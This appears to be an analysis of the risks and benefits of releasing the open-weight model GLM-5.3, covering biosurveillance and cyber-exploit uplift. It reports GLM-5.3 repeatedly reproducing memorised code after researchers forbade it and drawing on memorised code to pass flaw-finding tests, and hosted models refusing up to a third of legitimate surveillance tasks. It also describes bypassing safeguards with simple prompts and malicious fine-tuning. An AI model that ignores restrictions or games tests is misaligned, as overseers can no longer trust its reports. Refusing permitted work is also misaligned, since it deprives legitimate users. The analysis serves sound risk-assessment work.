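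Sampling sewage covers a whole city cheaply, but little of the genetic material in it comes from viruses that infect people. Nasal swabs contain far more of this viral material, but staff have to ask for them in busy public places. Kaufman (2024), in *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens*, reports that SecureBio's team collects about 30 swabs an hour.

A laboratory then extracts the DNA and RNA and sequences them, reading the order of the chemical letters in an enormous number of short fragments, called reads. The usual method, a PCR test, looks for one virus chosen in advance, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in the sample and so can detect a virus nobody was looking for. Kaufman estimates that when 1% of a city's people have caught covid in the past week, about one sewage read in ten million comes from the virus. A billion reads would then include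 about 100 from covid. At the same infection rate, influenza would supply between one and ten.

Next, software classifies the reads by comparing them with known genomes. SecureBio's software also flags reads in which part of a known virus is joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there, a sign of genetic engineering. When the team added modified virus particles to raw sewage, the software reached 79% to 89% of the best possible performance. Flagged reads raise an alarm, and an analyst decides whether it is serious.

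Confirmation and response can be harder than detection. Matus and Harrison (2026), in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, describe a programme that their company, Biobot, ran during the football World Cup. It sequenced 579 samples from 14 sites covering about 14 million people. At one site, Biobot repeatedly detected rubella reads that matched a vaccine or laboratory strain, and the most likely source was a research facility in the area. Biobot had no validated sewage test for rubella to confirm the finding. The company told its partners about worrying detections in under 12 hours on average, but health departments then wanted to know how much to trust a weak signal and how to explain it to the public. Matus and Harrison concluded that response needs more investment.

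| Step | Where a model can help | What else limits the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Choosing sites | Staff, access and volunteers |
| Sequencing | Very little | Laboratories and the cost of supplies |
| Classification | Running software, spotting unusual reads | Reference genomes |
| Alarm | Sorting flagged reads | Expert judgement |
| Confirmation | Suggesting a follow-up test | A validated test and a laboratory to run it |
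| Response | Drafting explanations | Health staff, money and treatments |

A model can find a virus only in reads that the laboratory has produced. SecureBio's own laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because supplies are expensive. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the fourteen days to three. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from better transport, laboratory automation and data handling, with little new research.

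### What language models contribute

General language models such as GLM-5.3 work with text and code, so they can follow an analyst's instructions, run the classification software and write up the result. Biological models trained on genetic sequences work with the letters of DNA or RNA. They can score how unusual a fragment looks or predict what a mutation does, but they can't read ordinary text such as an email from a health department. A decision about releasing one kind is little guide to releasing the other, because their useful and dangerous tasks differ. The two are connected mainly because a language model can operate a biological model as a tool, so each may become more useful when the other is available.

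The best evidence of AI helping a working surveillance programme comes from SecureBio. As the volume of sequencing grew, flagged reads threatened to overwhelm its human reviewers. SecureBio now gives each flagged read to frontier language models, with background data, a sequence search tool and a set of criteria. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human review load by about 80%.

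That is a large saving of expert time, but SecureBio has not reported how much it shortens the fourteen days, or how often the models dismiss something that a person would have pursued. These mistaken dismissals matter most. Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues tested AI agents on 100 surveillance tasks with known answers in *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, and found that the agents often dismissed a rare but dangerous organism as part of the background.

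Each agent in that study received sequencing data and the context a human analyst would have, and had to choose its own method. The researchers tried sixteen combinations of a model and the software that gives it tools. The best two, built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correctly answered about 50% of the tasks they attempted. The average across all sixteen was 35% for recognising genetic engineering and 20% for spotting anomalies, although only ten tasks tested the latter. Newer models would presumably do better. The agents usually picked suitable software but then made mistakes with thresholds or reference genomes, or misread the output.

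None of the sixteen combinations used an open-weight model, so the study has no direct figure for GLM-5.3. Some hosted models refused almost a third of the tasks, which is one reason to want open weights. But GPT-5.5 refused 29% with one set of tools and 8% with another, which suggests that a programme can avoid many refusals without changing its model. Confidentiality is also a weaker reason than it was for Hugging Face, because CASPER publishes much of its sewage data anyway. SecureBio does not say whether its reviewing models are open-weight. If they are hosted, the 80% saving belongs in the comparison case.

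### METAGENE-1

The clearest example of a model released for biosurveillance is METAGENE-1, a biological model with seven billion parameters. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, or letters, of genetic material from American sewage, and published the weights and training code.

In the main test of METAGENE-1, the model had to separate reads of viruses that infect people from other reads. It scored 92.96 on a scale where 100 is perfect and zero is no better than guessing. The next best genetic model, DNABERT-2, scored 87.92. The comparison leaves out the tools that surveillance programmes already use, even though the researchers used those tools to label the test data. They labelled a read as a pathogen when two conventional methods both matched it to a known human virus. A perfect score would therefore only reproduce what existing software can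 do. METAGENE-1 might still recognise viruses too unusual for the conventional methods, which would be a real gain, but this test could not show it.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simple anomaly detector. A model trained on sewage should predict ordinary sewage sequences well and foreign ones poorly, so they flagged any sequence the model predicted poorly enough to cross a fixed threshold. They tested the detector on 5,000 sequences each from sewage, the human genome, the mouse genome and a random generator. Its accuracy scores of 0.91 to 0.94 imply that it misjudged roughly 6% to 10% of the sequences in each comparison. The result is promising, but mouse DNA is a poor stand-in for a new virus, and the sewage sequences came from the model's own training data. The error rate is also far too high for routine use. Even if only one ordinary read in a thousand crossed the threshold, a sample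 of a billion reads would produce a million false alarms.

The team gave unusually detailed reasons for publishing METAGENE-1. It weighed the benefits for pandemic preparedness against the risk that someone would use such a model to design dangerous sequences, and judged that risk minimal. The model was no larger than the biggest open genetic models already available. It was trained on sequence fragments of 100 to 300 letters and could handle only short inputs, which suits detection much better than design. The team added that larger models would need a thorough safety evaluation before release.

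Releasing METAGENE-1 was sensible, but the argument for it rests mostly on low uplift. The team relied on the model's design instead of testing for misuse, and did not estimate how much sooner anyone would detect an outbreak with the model. In December 2024 Kaufman, one of the model's authors, still described detecting viruses by their novelty as a major research problem. SecureBio's March 2026 account of its detection system does not mention METAGENE-1. An assessor could credit the release with helping research, but so far not with detecting outbreaks earlier.

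### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2, another open genetic model, took a different precaution: they left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants, so the omission covers every virus that infects people. It was meant to make the model less useful for designing pathogens, but it also makes the model less useful for studying them.

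Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured the effect with 16 sets of laboratory results on mutations in human viruses. They compared Evo 2's ranking of the mutations with the measured ranking. The average correlation for the seven-billion-parameter version was 0.034, where zero means no relationship and one means perfect agreement. The model as published would be almost no help to a public health laboratory trying to decide which mutations in a circulating virus deserve attention.

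After Wei and colleagues trained the model further on viral sequences, its average rose to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed such viruses. The extra training took 28.9 hours on one data-centre processor and would cost less than $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Further training did less to make up for the omission in another test, where training on some groups of viruses helped little with more distant relatives.

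Defenders and attackers can do the same retraining, so the omission mainly affects people who cannot retrain the model. They may include more small public health laboratories than capable attackers, in which case the precaution hurts defenders more than it first appears to. The loss is small for now, because a correlation of 0.164 is still weak and a laboratory can use ESM 2 instead. It would grow if later models predicted mutations well enough for officials to rely on them. It could also be larger for anomaly detection, because a model trained without human viruses might score the common ones as just as unusual as a new one. Measuring the loss properly would require two versions of the same model, one trained with the missing viruses and one without.

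### The gain-of-function precedent

American officials faced a similar question a decade ago about gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Supporters said that knowing which mutations let a bird flu virus spread between mammals would improve surveillance, because health officials could look for those mutations in wild strains and prepare vaccines early. Opponents feared that a modified virus would escape or that somebody would copy the work.

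The National Institutes of Health commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) explains that Gryphon measured the change in risk from working with modified strains instead of natural ones. This was a marginal risk assessment with natural strains as the comparison case. Gryphon quantified the risk of laboratory accidents and partly quantified the security risks. It assessed the benefits separately.

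Gryphon accepted that knowing which mutations are dangerous could help officials rank animal flu strains by pandemic risk, but found that scientists could not reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its sequence and that surveillance of animals was patchy and slow. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought these limits removed most of the benefit, since the same mutation can have different effects in different strains and few countries collected enough samples to act on a warning. Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall defended the research, arguing that it had already produced important information unavailable from any other source. They also argued that the uncertainty of risk-benefit analysis weakened the moral case against the research.

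In one early response, the risk figures drew more technical scrutiny than the surveillance claims did. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages and covered only the chapter on accidents. Critics can recalculate a number more easily than they can check a description of a benefit. NSABB did ask its January 2016 meeting whether the study had overstated or understated any benefits (NSABB, *All Session I Presentations*, 2016).

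The precedent carries over to AI models fairly well. Like a better classifier, knowledge of a dangerous mutation protects nobody until someone collects the right sample and officials respond to the result. Gryphon also had to ask whether safer research could provide the same information. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) draws on interviews with 86 researchers, officials and industry representatives, partly to record the limits of the alternatives. For an AI release, the alternatives to check are hosted models and conventional software.

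### From days saved to defensive credit

An assessor can estimate the benefit of earlier warning by multiplying three numbers:

average time gained = days of earlier detection × share of the population monitored × chance that officials act on the alarm

The warning time gained should be measured from when somebody would otherwise have noticed the outbreak. Pandora Report (2026) notes that Uganda detected its 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a form of Ebola, in six days and completed its early response within two, so a sewage alarm on day seven would have added no warning time. Sequencing helps much more against an infection that spreads for weeks before people feel ill, which is what SecureBio designed its system to detect.

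In the example below, sequencing detects the outbreak first. The 14 million people Biobot covers are about 4% of the US population, and cutting fourteen days to three saves eleven. The remaining inputs are invented: officials act on half of alarms, AI review accounts for two of the eleven days saved, and an open-weight model saves a fifth of a day compared with a hosted one because it refuses fewer requests. The last column gives the average reduction in the number of people infected when the response begins, assuming that infections double every four days.

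| Case | Days earlier | Share monitored | Chance of action | Average time gained | Fewer infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole planned speed-up | 11 | 4% | 50% | 5.3 hours | 1.7% |
| AI review alone | 2 | 4% | 50% | 1 hour | 0.6% |
| AI review with wider monitoring | 2 | 50% | 50% | 12 hours | 7.3% |
| Open-weight model instead of a hosted one | 0.2 | 4% | 50% | 6 minutes | 0.07% |

The two days gained from AI review are worth twelve times as much when half the population is monitored. But wider monitoring costs money that a model release does not provide. Kaufman roughly estimated $10 million a year for a system that detects a new pathogen before one person in a thousand has caught it. IFP's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, a think-tank proposal, calls for up to $100 million a year for a federal system that pairs sequencing with frontier AI.

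Multiplying by the share monitored also understates the help when a disease spreads fast. An outbreak that begins in an unmonitored town will eventually reach a monitored city, and a few sites near large airports may catch a larger share of outbreaks than the 4% they monitor. The formula fits best when the warning has to come from the place where the outbreak starts. In other cases, the assessor needs to simulate how the disease spreads.

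### Evidence on help to attackers

The evidence on biological uplift differs greatly between computer-based and laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in 2026 that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology questions as novices without them. SecureBio reports that frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested in the expert's own field.

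Laboratory results are much weaker. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks from a virus-genetics workflow, some of them using language models from mid-2025. The models improved performance by an estimated factor of 1.42, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with a modest loss, no effect or a large gain. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still describes the gap between what AI can compute and what people can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. Trained biologists are most likely to turn such help into a working pathogen, but there seems to be no laboratory trial of how much models help them.

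None of these studies measured GLM-5.3, and their results can't be converted directly into a probability of attack. In the worked example, AI review reduces the expected harm of each attack by 0.6%, assuming that the harm from a deliberate outbreak is proportional to the number of people infected when the response begins. A release that made attacks more than about 0.6% more likely would therefore cause more harm than its help with review prevents. The break-even point is about 8% if half the population is monitored, and 0.07% for the open-weight model that replaces a hosted one. No existing study of uplift could detect an effect as small as 8%.

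This comparison is at least between two effects on the same disaster. Routine surveillance mostly concerns ordinary diseases. CASPER had detected measles 21 times by its March update. Earlier warnings of that kind can prevent illness every year, but they help a country prepare for an engineered virus only if the same system would also recognise that virus and officials would act in time. Adding the routine cases to the total would be the same mistake as letting prevented thefts offset a threat to the power grid. A useful response may also be least likely when it matters most, because health departments have plans and vaccines for measles but might have nothing to distribute after an early alarm about a new pathogen.

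Surveillance built for unknown pathogens deserves some credit against the catastrophic risk, because it is meant to reduce that risk. The last row of the table fits GLM-5.3 most closely, since surveillance programmes can already use hosted models. An assessor would need evidence of a programme that those models cannot serve before giving the release more than very small credit for biosurveillance.

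## Measuring what the same model gives attackers

If an assessor credits defenders with preventing 25 break-ins a year, the assessor also has to measure the help to attackers in break-ins a year, because 25 break-ins can't be subtracted from 130 solved exploit tasks.

### From test scores to break-ins per year

For each group of attackers, uplift in these units is the number of successful intrusions after the release minus the number in the comparison case:

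added intrusions = (A₁ × s₁) − (A₀ × s₀)

A is the number of attempts in a year and s is the share that succeed. The subscript 0 marks the comparison case and 1 marks the world after the release. In the zip-archive example, 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate would give the original 100 break-ins. The release adds 30 break-ins if attempts rise to 1,300 at the same success rate, or if the success rate rises to 13% with attempts unchanged. If some kinds of break-in do more damage than others, the assessor multiplies the number of each kind by its average harm.

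Tests of a model give only indirect evidence about s and almost none about A, which depends on how many people want to attack and what it costs them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests built from isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real attacks and the way each step depends on the one before. Scores can also include credit for partial progress that wouldn't let an attacker break in. ExploitBench awards points for milestones on the way to a working exploit, and in the CAISI evaluation Kimi K3 scored 32% without running its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks.

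In NIST's example, automating a fifth of an attacker's work allowed 25% more attacks in theory. If building exploits is that fifth and a new model only doubles the speed of building them, the increase is about 11%. That estimate would be much too low for an opportunist who could not build exploits at all before, and too low if the model also speeds up the rest of the work. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If the model halved the time for every step, the number of attacks could double.

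Simulated networks come closer to measuring whole attacks, but they leave out a lot. According to Digital Today, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, but AISI cautioned that the model had started with access to the network and that the target was easier than a real one. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk to small businesses with weak defences than of the risk to banks.

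The most useful study would resemble the virus-genetics trial, with some participants using the new model and others using only the existing substitutes. The main tests of GLM-5.3 instead measured the model working alone.

### How GLM-5.3 performed

In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's own tests, which appeared twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

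Fifty in 410 is about one in eight, but an attacker can run the model repeatedly. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit 73% of the time. The true figure is probably lower for a hard target, because successes tend to cluster on the easier flaws.

Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months, so its near tie with Mythos Preview, which was less than five months older, is surprising. The two results come from different tests, and a model can do unusually well on one. Closed models have also improved since Mythos Preview. KrASIA reported that, by Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at building exploits.

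The comparison with Mythos Preview is relevant to marginal risk mainly for attackers who could not get access to that model. An attacker already running an open model gained GLM-5.3's improvement over its predecessors. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured this improvement more directly and found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That finding agrees with Z.ai's own results, so the evidence for the improvement no longer comes only from the developer or a competitor.

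Irregular's tests covered more of an attack. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios. In those three, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, coordinated work across several machines and took the target data. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once, so three out of 13 is not a success rate that an assessor can put into the formula.

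Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original program can spot a planted change by comparing the two versions. But in some of these runs, the memorized code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so they should not all be discarded.

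Memorisation matters on both sides of the assessment, perhaps more for defenders. Defenders want open weights partly to examine private code, which the model cannot have memorised. Attackers who search public code keep the advantage of memorisation, although having memorised the original program will not help the model find a flaw that was always in it.

### Testing the worst case

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a test of the published version may understate the capabilities attackers will eventually have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers simulated a capable attacker by retraining the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden string of text. The retrained model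 still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Wei and colleagues have since used the same idea in a worst-case test of Evo 2, a biological model. They retrained it and showed how cheaply somebody could restore part of what the developers had left out. But the practice has not become standard in outside tests of open-weight models. Irregular, for example, tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3, so its results do not include anything that further training might add.

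GLM-5.3 shows how large that addition can be. According to its model card, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Z.ai calls the cyber capability emergent and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI's researchers did something similar to simulate an attacker.

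So the weights that Z.ai published in June could already support much stronger hacking than tests of GLM-5.2 had shown. A state agency with enough computing power and expertise might have done similar training itself and used the result instead of the August release. For such an attacker, the release added less than the doubling suggests. An opportunist could not have done the training, so they gained the full improvement from the release.

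Safeguards also offer little protection in the worst case. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well. Refusals can still slow down people who rent a hosted copy, so an assessor should give refusals some weight for opportunists but none for attackers with their own hardware.

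### Attacks built from published fixes

Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment comes closest to measuring uplift in money and time. In the experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out, including security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built a working attack against each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could lose files or saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page.

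Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $16,700 per version, including building a realistic test environment. A first attacker might pay an amount between those figures, while later ones could pay close to $1,000 if the preparation became a shared tool. Epoch spent around another $100,000 on Google Chrome without success. It considers this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

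The experiment had no comparison group using GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it cannot show how much of this ability the August release added. It also did not count victims. One exploit works against every vulnerable visitor, so the number of victims depends on how many people the attacker can lure to the page before their browsers update. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

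But the result does show that, during the patch gap, a published fix gives attackers a hint about a flaw that most users still have. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 still recognised the important ones.

A patch gap does little harm if building an exploit takes longer than the gap lasts. If the gap is seven days, an attacker who builds an exploit in two has five days to use it. Epoch's fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the limit was 48 hours. Firefox is a well-run project with short gaps. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study of flaws whose fixes are already public, argues that if even Firefox's gaps are long enough for attackers, most other software's gaps are too.

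In the earlier example, the defensive credit for repairing 100 flaws was about 0.6 prevented attacks a year, assuming attackers would have found only 6% of the flaws themselves. But publishing the repairs reveals all 100 flaws to attackers. If they used even one in an attack before users updated, the repairs would cause more attacks that year than they prevented.

Counting attacks slightly undervalues the repairs, though, because an attack through the patch gap soon stops working. Suppose it lasts five days, while an attack on an unrepaired flaw lasts 100. The 0.6 prevented attacks then amount to 60 days of attack, and attackers would have to exploit 12 of the 100 fixes to cancel that benefit. The estimate is sensitive to the length of the gap. If users took 52 days to update and attackers still needed two, each attack would last 50 days, and two exploited fixes would more than cancel the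 benefit.

How an assessor should count these attacks depends on whether the repair would have happened without the released model. If defenders needed the model to make the repair, attacks that exploit it reduce the defensive credit. If the repair would have happened anyway, perhaps because a company found the flaw with a closed model, the additional attacks are uplift. This second group could be large, because Project Glasswing and similar programmes use closed models to produce a stream of repairs, and anybody with GLM-5.3 can study the ones that become public. The harm from an open release therefore depends partly on how many repairs others publish.

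The Epoch experiment also helped defenders. The attacks on the latest versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in version 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder in the future.

### Why equal capability need not mean equal effect

Attackers and defenders need different things from a model, even if they use the same one with the same skill. An attacker needs only one way in and can ignore the flaws that the model misses. An attacker whose model fails seven times out of eight also loses only some computing time, whereas a maintainer who receives seven false reports for every real one loses several working days.

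Defenders also have more reason to care whether the model follows restrictions. Pogorelec reports that in a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after the researchers had forbidden it. That unreliability matters to a hospital that lets the model change settings on live systems, while a criminal may not care much how the model gets its answer. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

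Defenders have advantages of their own. They choose which software to run, and they can switch off features they don't need or replace a program that has too many flaws. A software maker can also search new code for flaws before releasing it. If it uses the same model as the attackers and puts in at least as much effort, it should find most of what they would find. It can then fix those flaws without any patch gap, because no user has the faulty version yet. Searching before release doesn't help with flaws in software that people have already installed.

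After producing an exploit, an attacker must still reach the victim, move from the first machine to something valuable, copy or damage it, and usually turn it into money. Defenders can interrupt any of these steps. If one attempt in eight produces an exploit and a quarter of those exploits lead to valuable data, about 3% of attempts succeed. Doubling the share of attempts that produce an exploit raises the success rate to about 6%, but better monitoring that halves the share of exploits leading to valuable data brings it back to about 3%. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 can also help with the later steps, which makes them a less dependable protection than when they required a skilled person.

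### Whether more searching favours attack or defence

A released model makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They use contest success functions, formulas that give an attacker's chance of success based on each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours attack at first and defence later.

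In the land version, a small army cannot guard a whole border, so an invader who gains more troops can send them through the gaps. Once the defenders have enough troops to cover the border, extra invaders have no gaps to slip through.

The software example is a program with ten serious flaws. Each side finds any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of the other. Attackers can get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders have not repaired. If defenders repair everything they find, the chance of this is p(1 − p) for a single flaw and 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰ for ten. The last column shows the result if defenders repair only half of what they find.

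| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers can get in, all found flaws repaired | Attackers can get in, half of found flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | over 99% |

The middle column rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument predicts. At first, better searching mostly gives attackers flaws that the defenders have missed, but later the defenders miss hardly any. The last column does not fall, because attackers also find nearly all the flaws and half of them are still open.

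Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that such effects may help explain the consequences of AI that scales up existing capabilities, and searching code for flaws is a good example. It is less clear whether it will reach the stage that favours defence. For that to happen, repair has to grow along with searching, and the low patch rate for Anthropic's reports suggests that it has not done so in volunteer projects.

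The supply of flaws also has to run low. AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl after other systems had found nothing, which suggests that the supply hadn't run low even in a heavily examined program, and every update can add new flaws. But most of curl's recent reports were of low severity, as one would expect if the worst flaws were becoming rare.

The assumption that the two sides search independently is probably too pessimistic for defenders. People using the same model will often find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first removes many that attackers would have found. But the table's assumption that a repair is instant and secret is too optimistic while the patch gap is open.

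Different programs are therefore likely to be at different stages. A browser maker that searches every version for flaws and updates its users weekly may be close to the point where better models favour defence, though the Firefox results suggest it has not passed that point. A clinic running a program that its maker abandoned years ago cannot reach that point, because nobody repairs the flaws and every improvement in searching helps only the attackers.

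## Estimating when defenders will have protection in place

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, a criminal with rented computing power could have started experimenting the same evening. A hospital running faulty software benefits from the release only after somebody uses the model to find the flaw, the software's maker repairs it and the hospital installs the repair. The adoption lag is the time between a model becoming available to defenders and the resulting protection being in place. If it is long, a release that helps both sides equally will help attackers first.

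### The sequence of delays

The delays begin at the software maker, where someone has to learn that the model exists and does the job better than the company's current tools. Managers then have to approve it, which can take longer for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm where a model file came from before testing how it behaves. Companies may also have to supply security controls that the provider of a hosted model would normally handle. The caution is reasonable, since researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model that made it leak project credentials.

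The company also needs hardware or a hosting contract, and staff who can tell a real flaw from a false one. Its engineers have to connect the model to the code, the test systems and the list of known bugs. After that, the model's reports can lead to repairs, which users still have to install.

To calculate the total delay, an assessor has to know which delays overlap. Commey points out that the durations of tasks done one after another add up, while parallel tasks take as long as the slowest one. All the figures in this table are invented except the 43 days, which is Verizon's latest median time to completely patch a flaw that attackers are known to use.

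| Step | Software maker | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the model | 14 days | 3 days |
| Approval | 60 days | None |
| Hardware or a host | 90 days, alongside approval | 1 day |
| Integration | 45 days | 14 days |
| Training staff to check results | 30 days, alongside integration | None |
| Repair | 30 days | Not needed |
| Installation by users | 43 days | Not needed |
| Total | 222 days | 18 days |

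Faster approval would not help this company, because it would still be waiting for its hardware. If it rented the model instead, approval would become the slower of the two and the company would save 30 days. The first five steps take 149 days in total and happen only once. After that, repairing each new flaw and installing the fix takes 73 days.

### Turning the delay into a discount

The formula q × e^(−λt) gives what a release has added by time t if people can use the model on the first day. Commey also considers a version with a lag, written ℓ, between the release and effective use. The release adds nothing until the lag ends, and from then on it adds the same as before. Averaged over the first year, the gain is therefore

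q × (e^(−λℓ) − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ

with ℓ measured in years. Take Commey's illustrative rates again, 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, with q set to 1. Without any lag, the release adds an average of 0.72 to the defenders over the year and 0.65 to the attackers. If defenders need 149 days to start using the model and attackers need 18, the averages become 0.36 and 0.60.

The 149-day lag therefore reverses the comparison. It lasts only 41% of a year but removes half of defenders' gain, because a release adds most in the early months, when few people have found a substitute.

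This discount covers only the time before defenders start using the model. An assessor can estimate what they achieve after that by following a batch of flaw reports through to installed fixes. The shares below are illustrative.

| Stage | Share that remains | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders report a flaw using the model | – | 1,000 |
| The flaw is valid | 60% | 600 |
| Other defenders would have missed it | 50% | 300 |
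| Maintainers fix it within the period | 40% | 120 |
| Users install the fix before attackers have a working attack | 50% | 60 |

Crediting the release with all 1,000 flaws would overstate the protection almost seventeenfold. If the 1,000 reports assume a full year's use, that number is also too high. With the model running for only 216 days, or 59% of the year, defenders would report about 590 flaws and end up with about 35 installed fixes. This calculation adjusts only for the share of the year, because the earlier formula also allows for defenders finding substitutes, and the table has already removed the flaws they would have found that way.

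The shares will change if the number of reports grows. Pesoli and colleagues stress that maintainers' capacity to check, repair and release does not automatically grow with the number of reports they receive. If maintainers can fix only 120 of these flaws in the period, 2,000 reports still lead to 60 installed fixes, or fewer if the extra checking takes time away from repairs.

The 60 installed fixes prevent fewer than 60 attacks, because attackers would not have found and used every flaw. Other defenders would have found half of the valid flaws, so attackers with similar tools might have found about half of these 60. If attackers use one in ten of the flaws they find, the fixes prevent about three attacks. The number would be lower if the flaws that other defenders missed are also harder for attackers to find.

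### How quickly users patch and attackers exploit

The best-known figures on patch installation come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises. The 13,000 organisations sampled had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists because attackers already use them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The incidents in the report date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI, so current patching times could well be longer.

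Qualys, a security company that supplied patching records to Verizon, published *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which tracks individual instances of a flaw. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it was only nine days.

The figures of nine and 43 days probably differ because companies patch most of their machines quickly and then spend weeks on the last few. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so 43 days is the safer estimate of how long a company stays exposed.

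The usual measure of attackers' speed is the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Google's security firm Mandiant estimates that this average was about minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began about a week before the patch was released. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

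The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the average is also minus seven days. Installing patches quickly would protect users from some of the attacks on the nine flaws, but defenders could have prevented the 97 days of attacks on the other flaw only by finding it sooner. A model that finds flaws may therefore be worth more than patching times alone suggest, as long as it finds the ones attackers are using.

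### How many security teams use AI

Surveys of security teams give some idea of how far organisations have got with approval and integration. In July 2025, ISC2 (2025), a membership body for security professionals, reported from 436 answers that 30% of respondents' teams had integrated AI security tools and another 42% were evaluating or testing them.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents used AI in their security work, up from 50% in 2025. But all 536 respondents came from organisations that were already adopting AI or planning to, which probably raises the figure. SANS Institute also names 14 sponsors, many of which sell security products.

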